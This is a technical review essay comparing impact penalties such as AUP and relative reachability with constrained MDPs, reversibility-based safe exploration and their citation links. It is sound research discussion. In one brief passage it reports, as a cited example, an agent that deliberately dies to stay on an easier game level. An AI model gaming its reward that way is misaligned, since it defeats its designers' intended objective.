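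The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that a single reward can always replace a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". It points out that for any single reward, some policy that never randomises is optimal. If every such policy does worse in the constrained problem than the best policy that randomises, then every single reward has an optimal policy that is not optimal for the constrained problem.

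With $n$ constraints, the robot has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. A designer might still want no randomisation, and the post acknowledges that a car or a website that randomises its actions is hard to hold accountable. In the example, the best policy without randomisation is the long route, which earns 1.5 less reward. In larger problems, even deciding whether any policy without randomisation meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

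Constrained problems also may not have a single policy that is best from every starting state, as ordinary MDPs always do. A budget is an average over starting states, so safe episodes can offset dangerous ones. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries start in a room with no vases. The robot can then take the short route on all the others and still meet the limit of 0.1 broken vases per delivery on average. The limit would give no protection to a household that owned vases.

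### Letting the weight change

A multiplier that keeps adjusting can push the robot toward an equal mixture of the two routes, which a fixed weight can't do. If the robot settled on the short route at a weight of 15, it would go over budget and the multiplier would rise. If it settled on the long route, the multiplier would fall, so the multiplier stays at 15 only when the robot mixes the routes equally.

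The process may not settle, however. The blog post simulates a similar one-state problem with two versions of the algorithm. When the multiplier adjusts faster than the policy, the policy approaches the right mixture, but with slow and worrying oscillations. When the multiplier adjusts more slowly, the policy keeps swinging from one extreme to the other. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two learning speeds use this slower multiplier.

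Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, deal with the oscillation by averaging. They study a broader class of problems, convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises any convex function $f$ of its occupancy measure. Constrained MDPs belong to this class. So does imitating an expert, where $f$ is the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's, and so does exploring as evenly as possible. They rewrite the problem as a game:

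$$\min_{x} f(x) = \min_{x} \max_{\lambda} \left( \lambda \cdot x - f^*(\lambda) \right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of costs, one for each state and action, and $f^*$ is a function derived from $f$, its Fenchel conjugate. For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-\lambda$. The algorithm repeats two steps for $K$ rounds and then takes an average:

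1. One player chooses the costs $\lambda$ in response to the policies so far.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for those costs.
3. After the last round, the algorithm returns the average of all the occupancy measures.

With suitable players, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In the two-route example, about half of the policies would take the short route, and the average of all the policies would be the correct mixture. A designer who kept only the last policy might get a robot that always takes the short route.

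The paper's title therefore holds only if the reward can change during training. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. A simple example is an agent that has to pull two levers equally often. Any fixed reward that makes it willing to pull both also makes it willing to pull only one.

### A fixed price and a fixed quantity

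If the designer tolerates no broken vases, the mixture problem disappears. The constrained robot always takes the long route, and so does a penalised robot with a penalty weight above 15. But the two designs respond differently when the reward changes.

Suppose deliveries become ten times as valuable, so that the routes earn 100 and 70. With a budget of 0.1, the robot still takes each route half the time, and the matching multiplier rises from 15 to 150. With a fixed weight of 15, the short route is now worth 97, and even a robot with a weight of 30 would switch to it. The weight has to be rescaled because it sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of harm, while a budget limits the harm directly. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for AUP, showing that if the designer multiplies the task reward by some number, the weight has to grow by the same factor to keep the agent's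 behaviour unchanged.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to constraints, but the constraint that would forbid their omelette is an impact budget of zero. A designer could allow more, though it is hard to know how much. Suppose an omelette is worth 10 and breaking the eggs has an impact of 1, while a shortcut that breaks a vase is worth 0.08 and has an impact of 0.5. Without discounting, any penalty weight between 0.16 and 10 makes the robot cook the omelette and spare the vase. Only a budget of exactly 1 does the same. With a budget of 0.9, the robot makes the omelette in only 90% of episodes. With 1.1, it uses the spare 0.1 to break the vase in 20% of episodes.

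A penalty seems better when nobody knows how much impact a task requires, because it weighs each effect against the reward it brings. A constraint suits a named hazard better, because its limit means the same thing when the reward changes. Each field has therefore probably chosen the form that suits its problem.

### An impact penalty as a cost function

A designer can nevertheless put an impact measure under a budget. Let $C_{AUP}(s,a)$ be the number that the weight multiplies in the AUP formula. It compares auxiliary Q-values. These assume the best policy for each auxiliary reward, so they depend on the environment but not on what the agent will actually do. Once these values are fixed, $C_{AUP}$ depends only on the state and the action, as a cost in a constrained MDP does. The designer can then solve

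$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_{AUP}}(\pi) \le d$$

and the AUP reward, $R - \lambda C_{AUP}$, is what a Lagrangian method would give the agent at weight $\lambda$. Overman and Bayati's method for language-model agents, which adjusts the weight of an AUP-style penalty to meet a safety target, already goes some way towards this.

The argument for a matching weight depends on the Q-values being fixed. If they instead measured how well the agent's current policy performed on each auxiliary reward, the cost would change with every change of policy, and the total cost would no longer be linear in the occupancy measure.

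An agent often learns the auxiliary Q-values while it learns the task, so the cost drifts during training. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges in finite worlds where the agent never stops trying every action. With $n$ auxiliary rewards, the penalty adds up $n$ differences between two Q-values, so if every estimate is within $\epsilon/2n$ of its limit, the penalty is within $\epsilon$ of its limit. Until the values settle, a measured cost below the budget is weak evidence that the agent is within the budget.

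If AUP is put under a budget, the size of the budget is still hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, finishing the task had a measured impact of exactly 1 because it ended the episode. An agent with a budget of 0.5 could finish in only about half of its episodes, and one with a budget well above 1 could use the rest to wedge the crate in a corner.

The same conversion works for other deviation measures. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of

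$$\sum_i w_i \, f\!\left( V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t) \right)$$

where $V_i$ measures how well the agent could do by one standard, such as reaching a certain state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses. To include delayed effects, they replace $V_i$ with its discounted average over the states that would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. This average still depends only on the state where the inaction begins.

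The baseline determines what the agent's state description has to include. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the description needs nothing extra, because the comparison begins from the agent's previous state. With a starting-state baseline, the description must also record the starting state if that state varies between episodes.

A penalty measured against an inaction baseline isn't yet a valid cost, because it can depend on more than the current state and action. For example, a robot that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt might be standing next to it at step three or at step ten. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would still have been whole at step three but broken by step ten. The penalty therefore differs between the two steps, even though the robot's state and action can be the same at both.

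The remedy is to track a pair of states, $(s_t, s^{\varnothing}_t)$, where the first is the real state and the second is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The cost is a function of this pair and the action. A world of 20 states can have up to 400 such pairs. If nothing happens by chance and every episode starts in the same way, a step counter can replace the second state. Otherwise, the agent needs a model of how the world would have changed if it had done nothing, which it never observes, and the designer has to decide whether the same chance events occur in the real and hypothetical worlds.

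### Costs that depend on how the world works

The comparison so far concerns one environment at a time. In a constrained MDP, the cost function is given as part of the problem. The agent computes an impact penalty from how the environment behaves, so the same penalty definition yields different costs in different environments.

Skalse and Abate make this difference precise in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023). They call a task "modal" if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The agent never has to go back, so what happens in an episode may not show whether it obeyed. They define a modal reward as a function $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$ of the state, the action and the transition function $\tau$, which gives the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. They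 say that the work on side effects by Krakovna, Turner and others fits naturally into this framework.

Their theorem shows that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in all environments, unless the modal reward ignores $\tau$ in every way that matters.

Suppose a robot can roll down a step into a kitchen. One house has a ramp back up and another doesn't. An undiscounted penalty on lost reachability is zero for entering the first kitchen and positive for entering the second, but a fixed cost for entering a kitchen must be the same in both. The designer could write a separate cost function for each house by listing all the states from which the robot can't return, but Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments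 they don't know in detail.

The theorem's standard is demanding because it requires a perfect ranking of all policies under every possible set of transition probabilities. If a designer's robots will work in similar houses, a fixed cost for broken vases could work well, since none of the robots can mend one. A cost could also depend on ramps if the state description included them. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent loses when an ordinary reward only approximates a task it can't express.

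A computed cost can also be wrong because the agent's beliefs are wrong. If a robot wrongly believes that it can mend vases, its reachability penalty for breaking one is close to zero, so the penalty gives the robot little reason to be careful. A given cost of 1 per broken vase applies whatever the robot believes.

Safe reinforcement learning also uses computed specifications. For example, an algorithm derives the hot-water tank's shield from a model, so the same requirement would block different actions if the inflow were faster. The choice between a given and a computed specification is therefore separate from the choice between a constraint and a penalty.

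### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate's other results concern goals that a designer states without reference to the transition function. They say that a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. A weaker test would require only that the desired policy be optimal under the reward. They show that almost anything passes this test, because every policy that neither randomises nor changes over time is optimal under some reward. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

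Under this definition, one reward can replace several only if the goal is to maximise a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore cannot represent a constraint, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. It also cannot represent strict priority, where the agent considers side effects only to choose between policies that do equally well at the task. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of individuals into those of a group.

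The two-route robot shows why a penalty can't reproduce a constraint's ranking of policies. With a budget of 0.1, policies improve as the probability $p$ of taking the short route rises from 0 to 0.5. Policies with $p$ just above 0.5 are worse than all of these, and policies keep getting worse as $p$ rises to 1. The penalised value is $7 + p(3 - 0.2\lambda)$. As $p$ increases, this rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level, depending on $\lambda$, so no fixed $\lambda$ can make it rise and then drop.

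The same robot violates independence, a well-known axiom of rational choice. Under this axiom, someone who prefers B to A should still prefer B when there is some fixed chance that they will get C instead of either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes independence among five conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. Under the budget, the long route is better than the short one, which breaks the limit. The order reverses if, whichever route the robot chooses, there is a one-half chance that it will get the long route instead. Choosing the long route then gives the long route for certain, while choosing the short route gives a half-and-half mixture of the two, which is better because it earns 8.5 within the budget.

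Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether cases like this count against the axioms or against the goals. The answer may depend on who holds the goal. A company with a thousand robots can reasonably want at most 100 broken vases per thousand deliveries and as much speed as possible within that limit, and sending half the robots each way achieves this. It is harder to explain why a single owner should prefer a robot that tosses a coin to one that is always careful, when one that is always careless is worse than both.

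Constraints on averages, however, handle risk no better than penalties do. A certain cost of 1 and a 10% chance of a cost of 10 have the same expected total, so they are equivalent under every penalty weight and every budget on that total. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't, in general, replace the reward with a new one whose total is a risk-averse function of the old total, such as exponential utility. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all histories in the same way, then one total is a rescaled version of the other plus a constant.

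This is because a reward for the latest step can't depend on earlier gains and losses unless the agent can reach each state in only one way, so that the state records the history. In other environments, algorithms for CVaR typically add a running total to the state, which supplies some of the missing history.

### Comparing 17 ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to 17 formalisms, which are ways of turning a goal into something an agent can optimise. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs, and these results matter most here:

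| Formalism | How it ranks policies | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | By expected discounted total | Small changes in a policy can cause only small changes in its value |
| Function of the whole history | By the expected value of any function of what happened | Can't express indifference above a threshold probability |
| Function of one expected total | By any function applied after averaging | Can express such a threshold |
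| Function of several expected totals | By any function of several averages | As expressive as any function of the occupancy measure |
| Ordering of several expected totals | By any ranking of lists of averages | More expressive still, as it includes strict priorities that no single number can represent |
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a formula is true | Can express some rankings that ordinary rewards can't, and the reverse |

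A constrained MDP can be expressed as an ordering over several expected totals, which can capture far more objectives than ordinary rewards can. The threshold result also shows that a penalty cannot reproduce a limit, which is a threshold on an average, even if the penalty depends on the agent's entire history. Suppose the goal is to make an event at least 50% likely, with no preference for probabilities above that. A score for each history that rewards the agent for reaching 50% will also reward it for making the event more likely still.

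The result on ordinary rewards shows a weakness that discounted penalties and budgets share. Suppose a robot that runs forever has a 0.1% chance of breaking its vase at each step. The vase is certain to break eventually, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted cost of the breakage is only about 0.09, so the robot meets a budget of 0.1. Under a formula that requires the vase never to break, this policy has a value of 0 and a perfectly careful policy has a value of 1. A designer who means "never" should therefore probably use a formula and a shield, or a budget of exactly zero.

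More expressive formalisms aren't necessarily better to use. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general, and they did not study how hard each one is to use. To match every function of the occupancy measure, a designer may need a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state. For the 20-state room with two vases and five actions, that means $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ rewards. They also considered only policies that depend on the current state alone, and some of their results don't carry over to agents with memory.

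The comparison covers one environment at a time, so it leaves out the main advantage of impact penalties, which is that they carry over better than constraints from one environment to another. AUP with fixed auxiliary values counts as an ordinary reward, near the bottom of the ranking, even though no ordinary reward can reproduce its behaviour across all environments. Constraints can express more within a single environment. A budget on a computed impact measure would have both advantages, but the designer would still have to choose the budget.

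The main terms of the two literatures correspond as follows:

| Impact penalties | Constrained MDPs | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight, which the designer chooses | Lagrange multiplier, which follows from the budget | No fixed weight singles out a policy that has to randomise |
| Impact of an action, with fixed auxiliary values | Cost function | The impact changes with the environment's dynamics, and a given cost doesn't |
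| Stepwise inaction baseline | Cost that depends on the current state and action | Delayed effects require a model of what inaction would lead to |
| Inaction baseline | Cost on a pair of states, one real and one imagined | The agent never observes the imagined state |
| Lowering the weight until the agent is useful | Raising the budget until the task is possible | The agent can spend unused budget on avoidable harm |
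| Very large weight | Budget of zero | The weight that is large enough depends on the size of the reward |

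## Reversibility, an idea both literatures reached

A constraint usually limits a hazard that someone has named. Some safe reinforcement learning researchers, however, have constrained the agent to states it can return from, which doesn't require a list of hazards. Breaking a vase violates this constraint even if nobody thought of vases, because no action can restore the vase. Impact penalties such as relative reachability use much the same idea.

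### A rover that has to get home

Many exploration algorithms are guaranteed to learn efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that these guarantees typically assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash or a skier who can end up in a valley with no lift.

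Moldovan and Abbeel therefore make the ability to return a requirement. Suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ P_{\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T) \right] \ge \delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, and the average covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. The agent has to use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. If the way home is up in one possible world and left in another, a route exists in both, but an agent that doesn't know which world it is in may not find it.

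Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm repeats these steps after every move:

1. It replaces the possible worlds with a single average one, and makes a deduction for each uncertain move. If the agent has an 80% chance of being able to climb a slope, the deduction is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$.
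2. It finds the best return policy, which gives a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from each state.
3. It maximises reward plus a bonus for exploring, subject to the average chance of getting home staying above $\delta$.

The last step is a constrained MDP, but the algorithm computes the constrained quantity from the agent's beliefs about the world. Skalse and Abate later called this kind of task modal.

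Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover had reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
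|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety helped performance here, since a stranded rover can't explore. But the rover did best under a requirement that allowed a 30% chance of not getting home, which few operators would accept for a real rover. Without the deductions, when a 98% requirement was applied to the average world, the rover did as badly as with no requirement.

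*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later algorithm that has similar guarantees but needs less computation. The algorithm starts from places known to be safe and expands outwards.

### Reset policies and reachability analysis

Moldovan and Abbeel's planner works only in a world with a small number of states. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to robots with neural-network policies, to spare researchers the work of resetting the robot and its surroundings after every attempt. Its agent learns a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that undoes it.

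The reset policy earns reward for reaching states like those in which episodes start. If this reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its Q-value for an action is roughly the chance that the agent can still get back to such a state afterwards. The agent checks this value before each action of the forward policy, and if it is below a threshold, the agent cancels the action and switches to the reset policy. A person has to step in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

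In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as a standard agent and eventually earned as much reward. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as the standard agent and earned more reward.

Like the alignment researchers, Eysenbach and colleagues doubt that people can write enough safety rules by hand, and they suggest that the reset policy learns such rules automatically. But someone still has to define what counts as reset. In the running tasks, the reset reward depended on the robot's position, whether it was standing and how much effort it used, so a robot that broke a vase on the way and came back upright would have counted as reset.

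Control engineers reached a related idea through reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can still reach a safe region or stay inside one. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between a controller that acts to keep the system within its limits and a disturbance that acts to push it out. The safe set contains every state from which the controller can keep the system within those limits, whatever the disturbance does.

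Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At a speed of 2 metres per second it needs 1 metre to stop, so it is in the safe set. At 3 metres per second it needs 2.25 metres, so it is outside the set, although it hasn't hit anything. If a slippery floor might reduce its braking to 0.8 metres per second every second, the robot could need 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so it is no longer in the safe set at that speed.

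The learning algorithm can take any action inside the safe set, but at the edge a precomputed safe action overrides it. Fisac and colleagues also let the system update its estimate of the disturbance from experience and intervene early when its predictions start to fail. With this method, a real quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing, and it retreated when the researchers turned on a fan it had never encountered.

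The guarantee is stronger than that of a learned reset policy, but the amount of computation becomes very large as the number of variables grows. As with a shield, the designer also has to state the limits.

### What relative reachability kept and what it changed

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues name all of this work as the main general approach to side effects at the time. They kept its central quantity, the agent's ability to reach a state, and changed three other things:

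| Design choice | Return-based safe exploration | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| What should stay reachable | The home or starting state | All states, on average |
| Point of comparison | The start | What would have happened had the agent just done nothing |
| Effect on the agent | A constraint | A penalty |

Their experiments support averaging over all states. In the box world, a penalty for being unable to return to the baseline failed with every baseline they tried, because pushing the box at all made it impossible to return.

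The evidence about the starting state is less direct. Krakovna and colleagues argue that an agent required to keep its starting state reachable will interfere with other people's irreversible actions, such as eating sushi. Yet in their sushi test, an agent with the return-to-start penalty left the dish alone. The conveyor belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's behavior. The argument still applies where interfering would keep the starting state reachable.

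In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues showed that rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is a special case of their future-task reward, in which returning is the only possible future task. Their method includes that task among many others.

### The omelette objection, from both sides

Krakovna and colleagues' best-known objection to the older work is that a strict requirement to be able to return forbids making an omelette.

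A looser requirement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a cooking robot breaks its first egg on step 50, and its owner has a 1% chance of recalling it at each step. The chance of a recall before the egg breaks is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%, and afterwards the robot can't restore the kitchen. Cooking is therefore $\delta$-safe only if $\delta$ is at most 0.395. At that level the robot may cook, but once the egg is broken, its chance of return is zero, so the requirement no longer restrains it, even from setting the kitchen on fire.

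Ray and colleagues, who favour constraints, make the same objection. They accept that reversibility can be a good rule of thumb in robotics, but consider it irrelevant in many more cases because "it rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". They credit the point to Pecka and Svoboda's 2014 survey of safe exploration, so the objection was in the safe reinforcement learning literature before relative reachability existed.

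Krakovna and colleagues refine reversibility, while Ray and colleagues drop it in favour of stated or learned costs. Such costs can exempt harmless irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to cook, but unlike reversibility, they don't protect things that nobody mentioned.

The objection is fair if reversibility is meant as a general definition of safety, but its inventors didn't need one. A rover can explore Mars without doing anything like breaking eggs. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can undo at least one of the best ways to finish its task, which rules out making omelettes. They also acknowledge that their method treats breaking a wine glass like pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of manual reset its own penalty, but the designer would then be back to writing a list, this time of resets and their penalties.

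### Learning what can't be undone

Relative reachability needs to know which states lead to which, and to calculate its baseline from a model. Other researchers have tried to learn irreversibility from recorded behaviour instead. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function $h$ that assigns a number to each state and tends to rise as time passes. One version maximises

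$$\mathbb{E}\left[ h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t) \right] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t) \right)^2 \right]$$

The first term rewards increases in $h$ and the second keeps every change small. If the agent moves back and forth between two squares equally often, the increases and decreases in the first term cancel out, so the best difference in $h$ between the squares is zero. A vase only goes from whole to broken, so nothing cancels and the best increase is $1/(2\lambda)$. The agent then loses reward in proportion to any increase in $h$.

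Rahaman and colleagues use data from an agent that acts at random, because an expert's behaviour could be misleading. In recordings of someone mending pottery, for example, broken vases come before whole ones.

In a seven-by-seven world with vases, $h$ stayed level as the agent moved around and jumped by about the same amount whenever it broke a vase. This improves on undiscounted relative reachability, under which each additional broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. In Sokoban, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

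The method can treat harmless one-way changes as damage. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, $h$ partly tracked the clock. The penalty also has no baseline for inaction, so it would probably penalize the agent when someone else eats the sushi, which could again lead the agent to interfere.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) applies the same intuition by training a neural network to predict which of two shuffled moments from a recording came first. Ferret (2021), who helped develop the method, illustrates it in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* with a glass and a rubber ball. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the network can predict the order with high confidence. The ball bounces back up, so the network's prediction is only a guess. The method treats a change as irreversible if the network's confidence exceeds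 a threshold.

The agent can use this estimate to penalize irreversible actions or to block them. In a test with a path across a lawn, a standard agent took shortcuts and turned the grass brown, while an agent with the penalty stayed on the path. The test is essentially the vase problem, because the task reward did not penalize damage to the grass.

The filter worked best at balancing a pole on a cart. With a suitable threshold, even an agent that chose its actions at random kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. In Sokoban, Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible action, so a perfect filter would make them impossible. An agent with the penalty solved nearly all of them. The omelette objection therefore matters in practice when choosing between the filter and the penalty, which are two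 versions of the same method.

Later work adds human judgement or a way to recover. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) has a person label recent states as reversible or not whenever the agent needs rescuing. Since the agent can't leave an irreversible state by itself, the person can find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about ten labels for 1,000 steps. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the sorting method for looking only a fixed distance ahead, relying on a single threshold and being unable to repair a mistake. It proposes combining a running estimate of reversibility with an explicit rollback. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark for learning without manual resets.

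### Declaring what software can undo

Much of the 2026 work on irreversible actions is about software agents, and people often specify which actions these agents can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, and its default gate requires confirmation before any action in the three least reversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can reverse from those it can only compensate for, such as by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. *Revisable by Design* (2026) shows why these distinctions matter when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. If 80% of the actions in a task are easy to undo, an agent that has taken 50 can expect at least ten to be hard or impossible to undo.

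A developer can usually say whether a tool has an undo function without knowing what an agent will use it for, so reversibility is easier to specify than a list of harms. But it still doesn't measure the size of an effect, since deleting a scratch file and deleting a company's accounts are equally irreversible without a backup. *Can You Undo It?* therefore uses reversibility to supplement judgments of severity and permission, not to replace them. It also notes that people may remember a public message after the agent has deleted it, so an action can be reversible in the software and still do lasting harm.

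### Rediscovery or inheritance

The citations mostly suggest that the side-effects literature took the idea of reversibility from safe reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel, Eysenbach and colleagues, and Fisac and colleagues. They also test a version of the older reversibility criterion against their own, relative reachability, and thank Fisac for conversations about the work. Attainable utility preservation generalises relative reachability, so it inherits the idea indirectly.

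The influence ran mainly one way at first. Moldovan and Abbeel could hardly have cited the impact literature, since Armstrong's first post on impact appeared the same year as their paper. Eysenbach and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel but no work on side effects, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared the year before. By 2019, papers by Rahaman et al. and Ray et al. were citing both literatures.

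The alignment researchers' question seems to have arisen independently. Armstrong's comparison with a world without the AI didn't depend on whether the AI could return to an earlier state. Relative reachability combined that question with a measure from safe exploration.

Others considered undoing actions before either literature did. Fisac and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel as an inspiration, but draw their game-based analysis from an older line of control theory. *POLAR* (2026), which scores the reversibility of software agents' actions, traces the concept to both classical planning and reinforcement learning. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner could already restore conditions that users had named.

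## How much the two literatures cite each other

Vaskov and colleagues' comparison with braking resembles an inaction baseline, yet they cited no work on impact measures. Reference lists suggest that the two fields do cite each other, but unevenly. Side-effect researchers cite a fair amount of safe reinforcement learning, though little of it concerns constrained MDPs. Recent surveys of safe reinforcement learning cite alignment researchers' problem list and test environments, but mostly not their penalties.

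There seems to be no published citation study of the two fields, so the evidence is a hand count of citations in a small sample. The sample covers five papers on side effects from 2018 to 2021, the complete reference lists of two recent surveys of safe reinforcement learning, and the introduction to a third survey. Five papers by overlapping groups of authors can't represent everyone who works on side effects, and a survey may leave out work that specialists know well.

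### What side-effect researchers cite

The five papers have 138 references between them, and 37 of these (27%) are to work on constrained MDPs, safe exploration, risk-sensitive learning or reachability analysis. Which references belong in this group is partly a matter of judgement. Leaving out Saunders and colleagues' work on human intervention, for example, reduces the 37 to 33 (24%).

| Paper | Safe reinforcement learning references | Examples | How the authors treat this work |
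|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability | 13 of 36 | García and Fernández; Moldovan and Abbeel; Fisac and colleagues | They test a reachability criterion against their own and explain why other methods fall short |
| Turner and colleagues, AUP | 8 of 27 | Altman's book; García and Fernández; Moldovan and Abbeel | They set it aside in two short passages but expect AUP to be compatible with it |
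| Turner and colleagues, AUP in SafeLife | 7 of 24 | Altman's book; Achiam and colleagues; Ray and colleagues | They set it aside in four sentences and again expect compatibility |
| Krakovna and colleagues, future tasks | 5 of 26 | Moldovan and Abbeel; Eysenbach and colleagues | They test a reward for reversibility and say that the two kinds of method can be combined |
| Lindner and colleagues, challenges for impact penalties | 4 of 25 | García and Fernández; Ray and colleagues | They exclude safe exploration by definition but borrow the idea of a Lagrange multiplier |

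The share falls from 36% in the first paper to 16% in the last. By 2021 there were about a dozen papers on side effects to cite, roughly twice as many as Krakovna and colleagues cited in the first paper, and these took up more of the reference list. The drop therefore probably doesn't mean that the authors lost interest.

All five papers cite Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy, and four cite García and Fernández's survey. Only six of the 37 references are to work mainly about constrained MDPs. The two AUP papers account for five of these, and only the SafeLife paper cites Constrained Policy Optimization. The relative reachability paper has the most references to safe reinforcement learning, but it does not cite Altman's book. So these researchers were mostly reading about safe exploration, where they found the idea of reversibility, and much less about constrained MDPs, which now dominate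 safe reinforcement learning.

Some citations also show little engagement with the cited work. Four of the papers cite Saunders and colleagues, but two of these, by Turner and colleagues and by Lindner and colleagues, do so only for an example of an agent that exploits its game, such as by dying on purpose to stay on an easier level. Neither paper discusses the human overseer, who was the focus of that research.

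Side-effect papers generally cite safe reinforcement learning only briefly, as both AUP papers do. The work on relative reachability and future tasks engages with it more, testing the older reversibility criterion as a competing method and showing where it fails. However, none of the five papers includes an experiment with a constrained algorithm such as CPO or PPO-Lagrangian.

The descriptions of safe reinforcement learning in Turner's papers became more accurate. In 2019, Turner and colleagues wrote that the field focuses on mistakes during training. A year later, Turner and colleagues added that it also tries to ensure that the learned policy satisfies certain constraints. By then they also cited Ray and colleagues' paper on Safety Gym.

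Krakovna and colleagues give the most balanced account. They call safe exploration a learning problem and side effects a reward design problem, but note that many safe exploration methods work by changing the agent's incentives and so might reduce side effects too. They conclude that each kind of method only partly solves the other's problem. That seems right, although none of the five papers reports an experiment combining an impact penalty with a method for preventing accidents in training.

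Lindner and colleagues separate their topic from safe exploration by imagining an oracle that could find the best policy for whatever reward the designer wrote. Their paper is about the side effects that would still occur, and they count any that the oracle would prevent as safe exploration problems.

This boundary excludes accidents during learning but not constraints, since an oracle could also find the best policy that satisfies a constraint. Lindner and colleagues return to constraints when they discuss the penalty weight, which they note can be read as the Lagrange multiplier for an implied set of constraints. They cite Ray and colleagues for the view that constraints are a natural way to state some common safety problems.

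### What survey authors cite

García and Fernández's 2015 survey came out a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and three years before relative reachability was introduced. It therefore can't show whether safe reinforcement learning researchers neglect impact penalties, and the later surveys are a better test.

| Survey | Work on side effects or AI safety problems | What the authors use it for |
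|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, introduction | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *AI Safety Gridworlds* | An open challenge; a benchmark |
| Wachi and colleagues | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Evidence that safety is essential in real applications |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *AI Safety Gridworlds*; SafeLife | Motivation; a link to alignment; two benchmarks |

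*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a set of small test environments from DeepMind, including the one where a box can get stuck in a corner.

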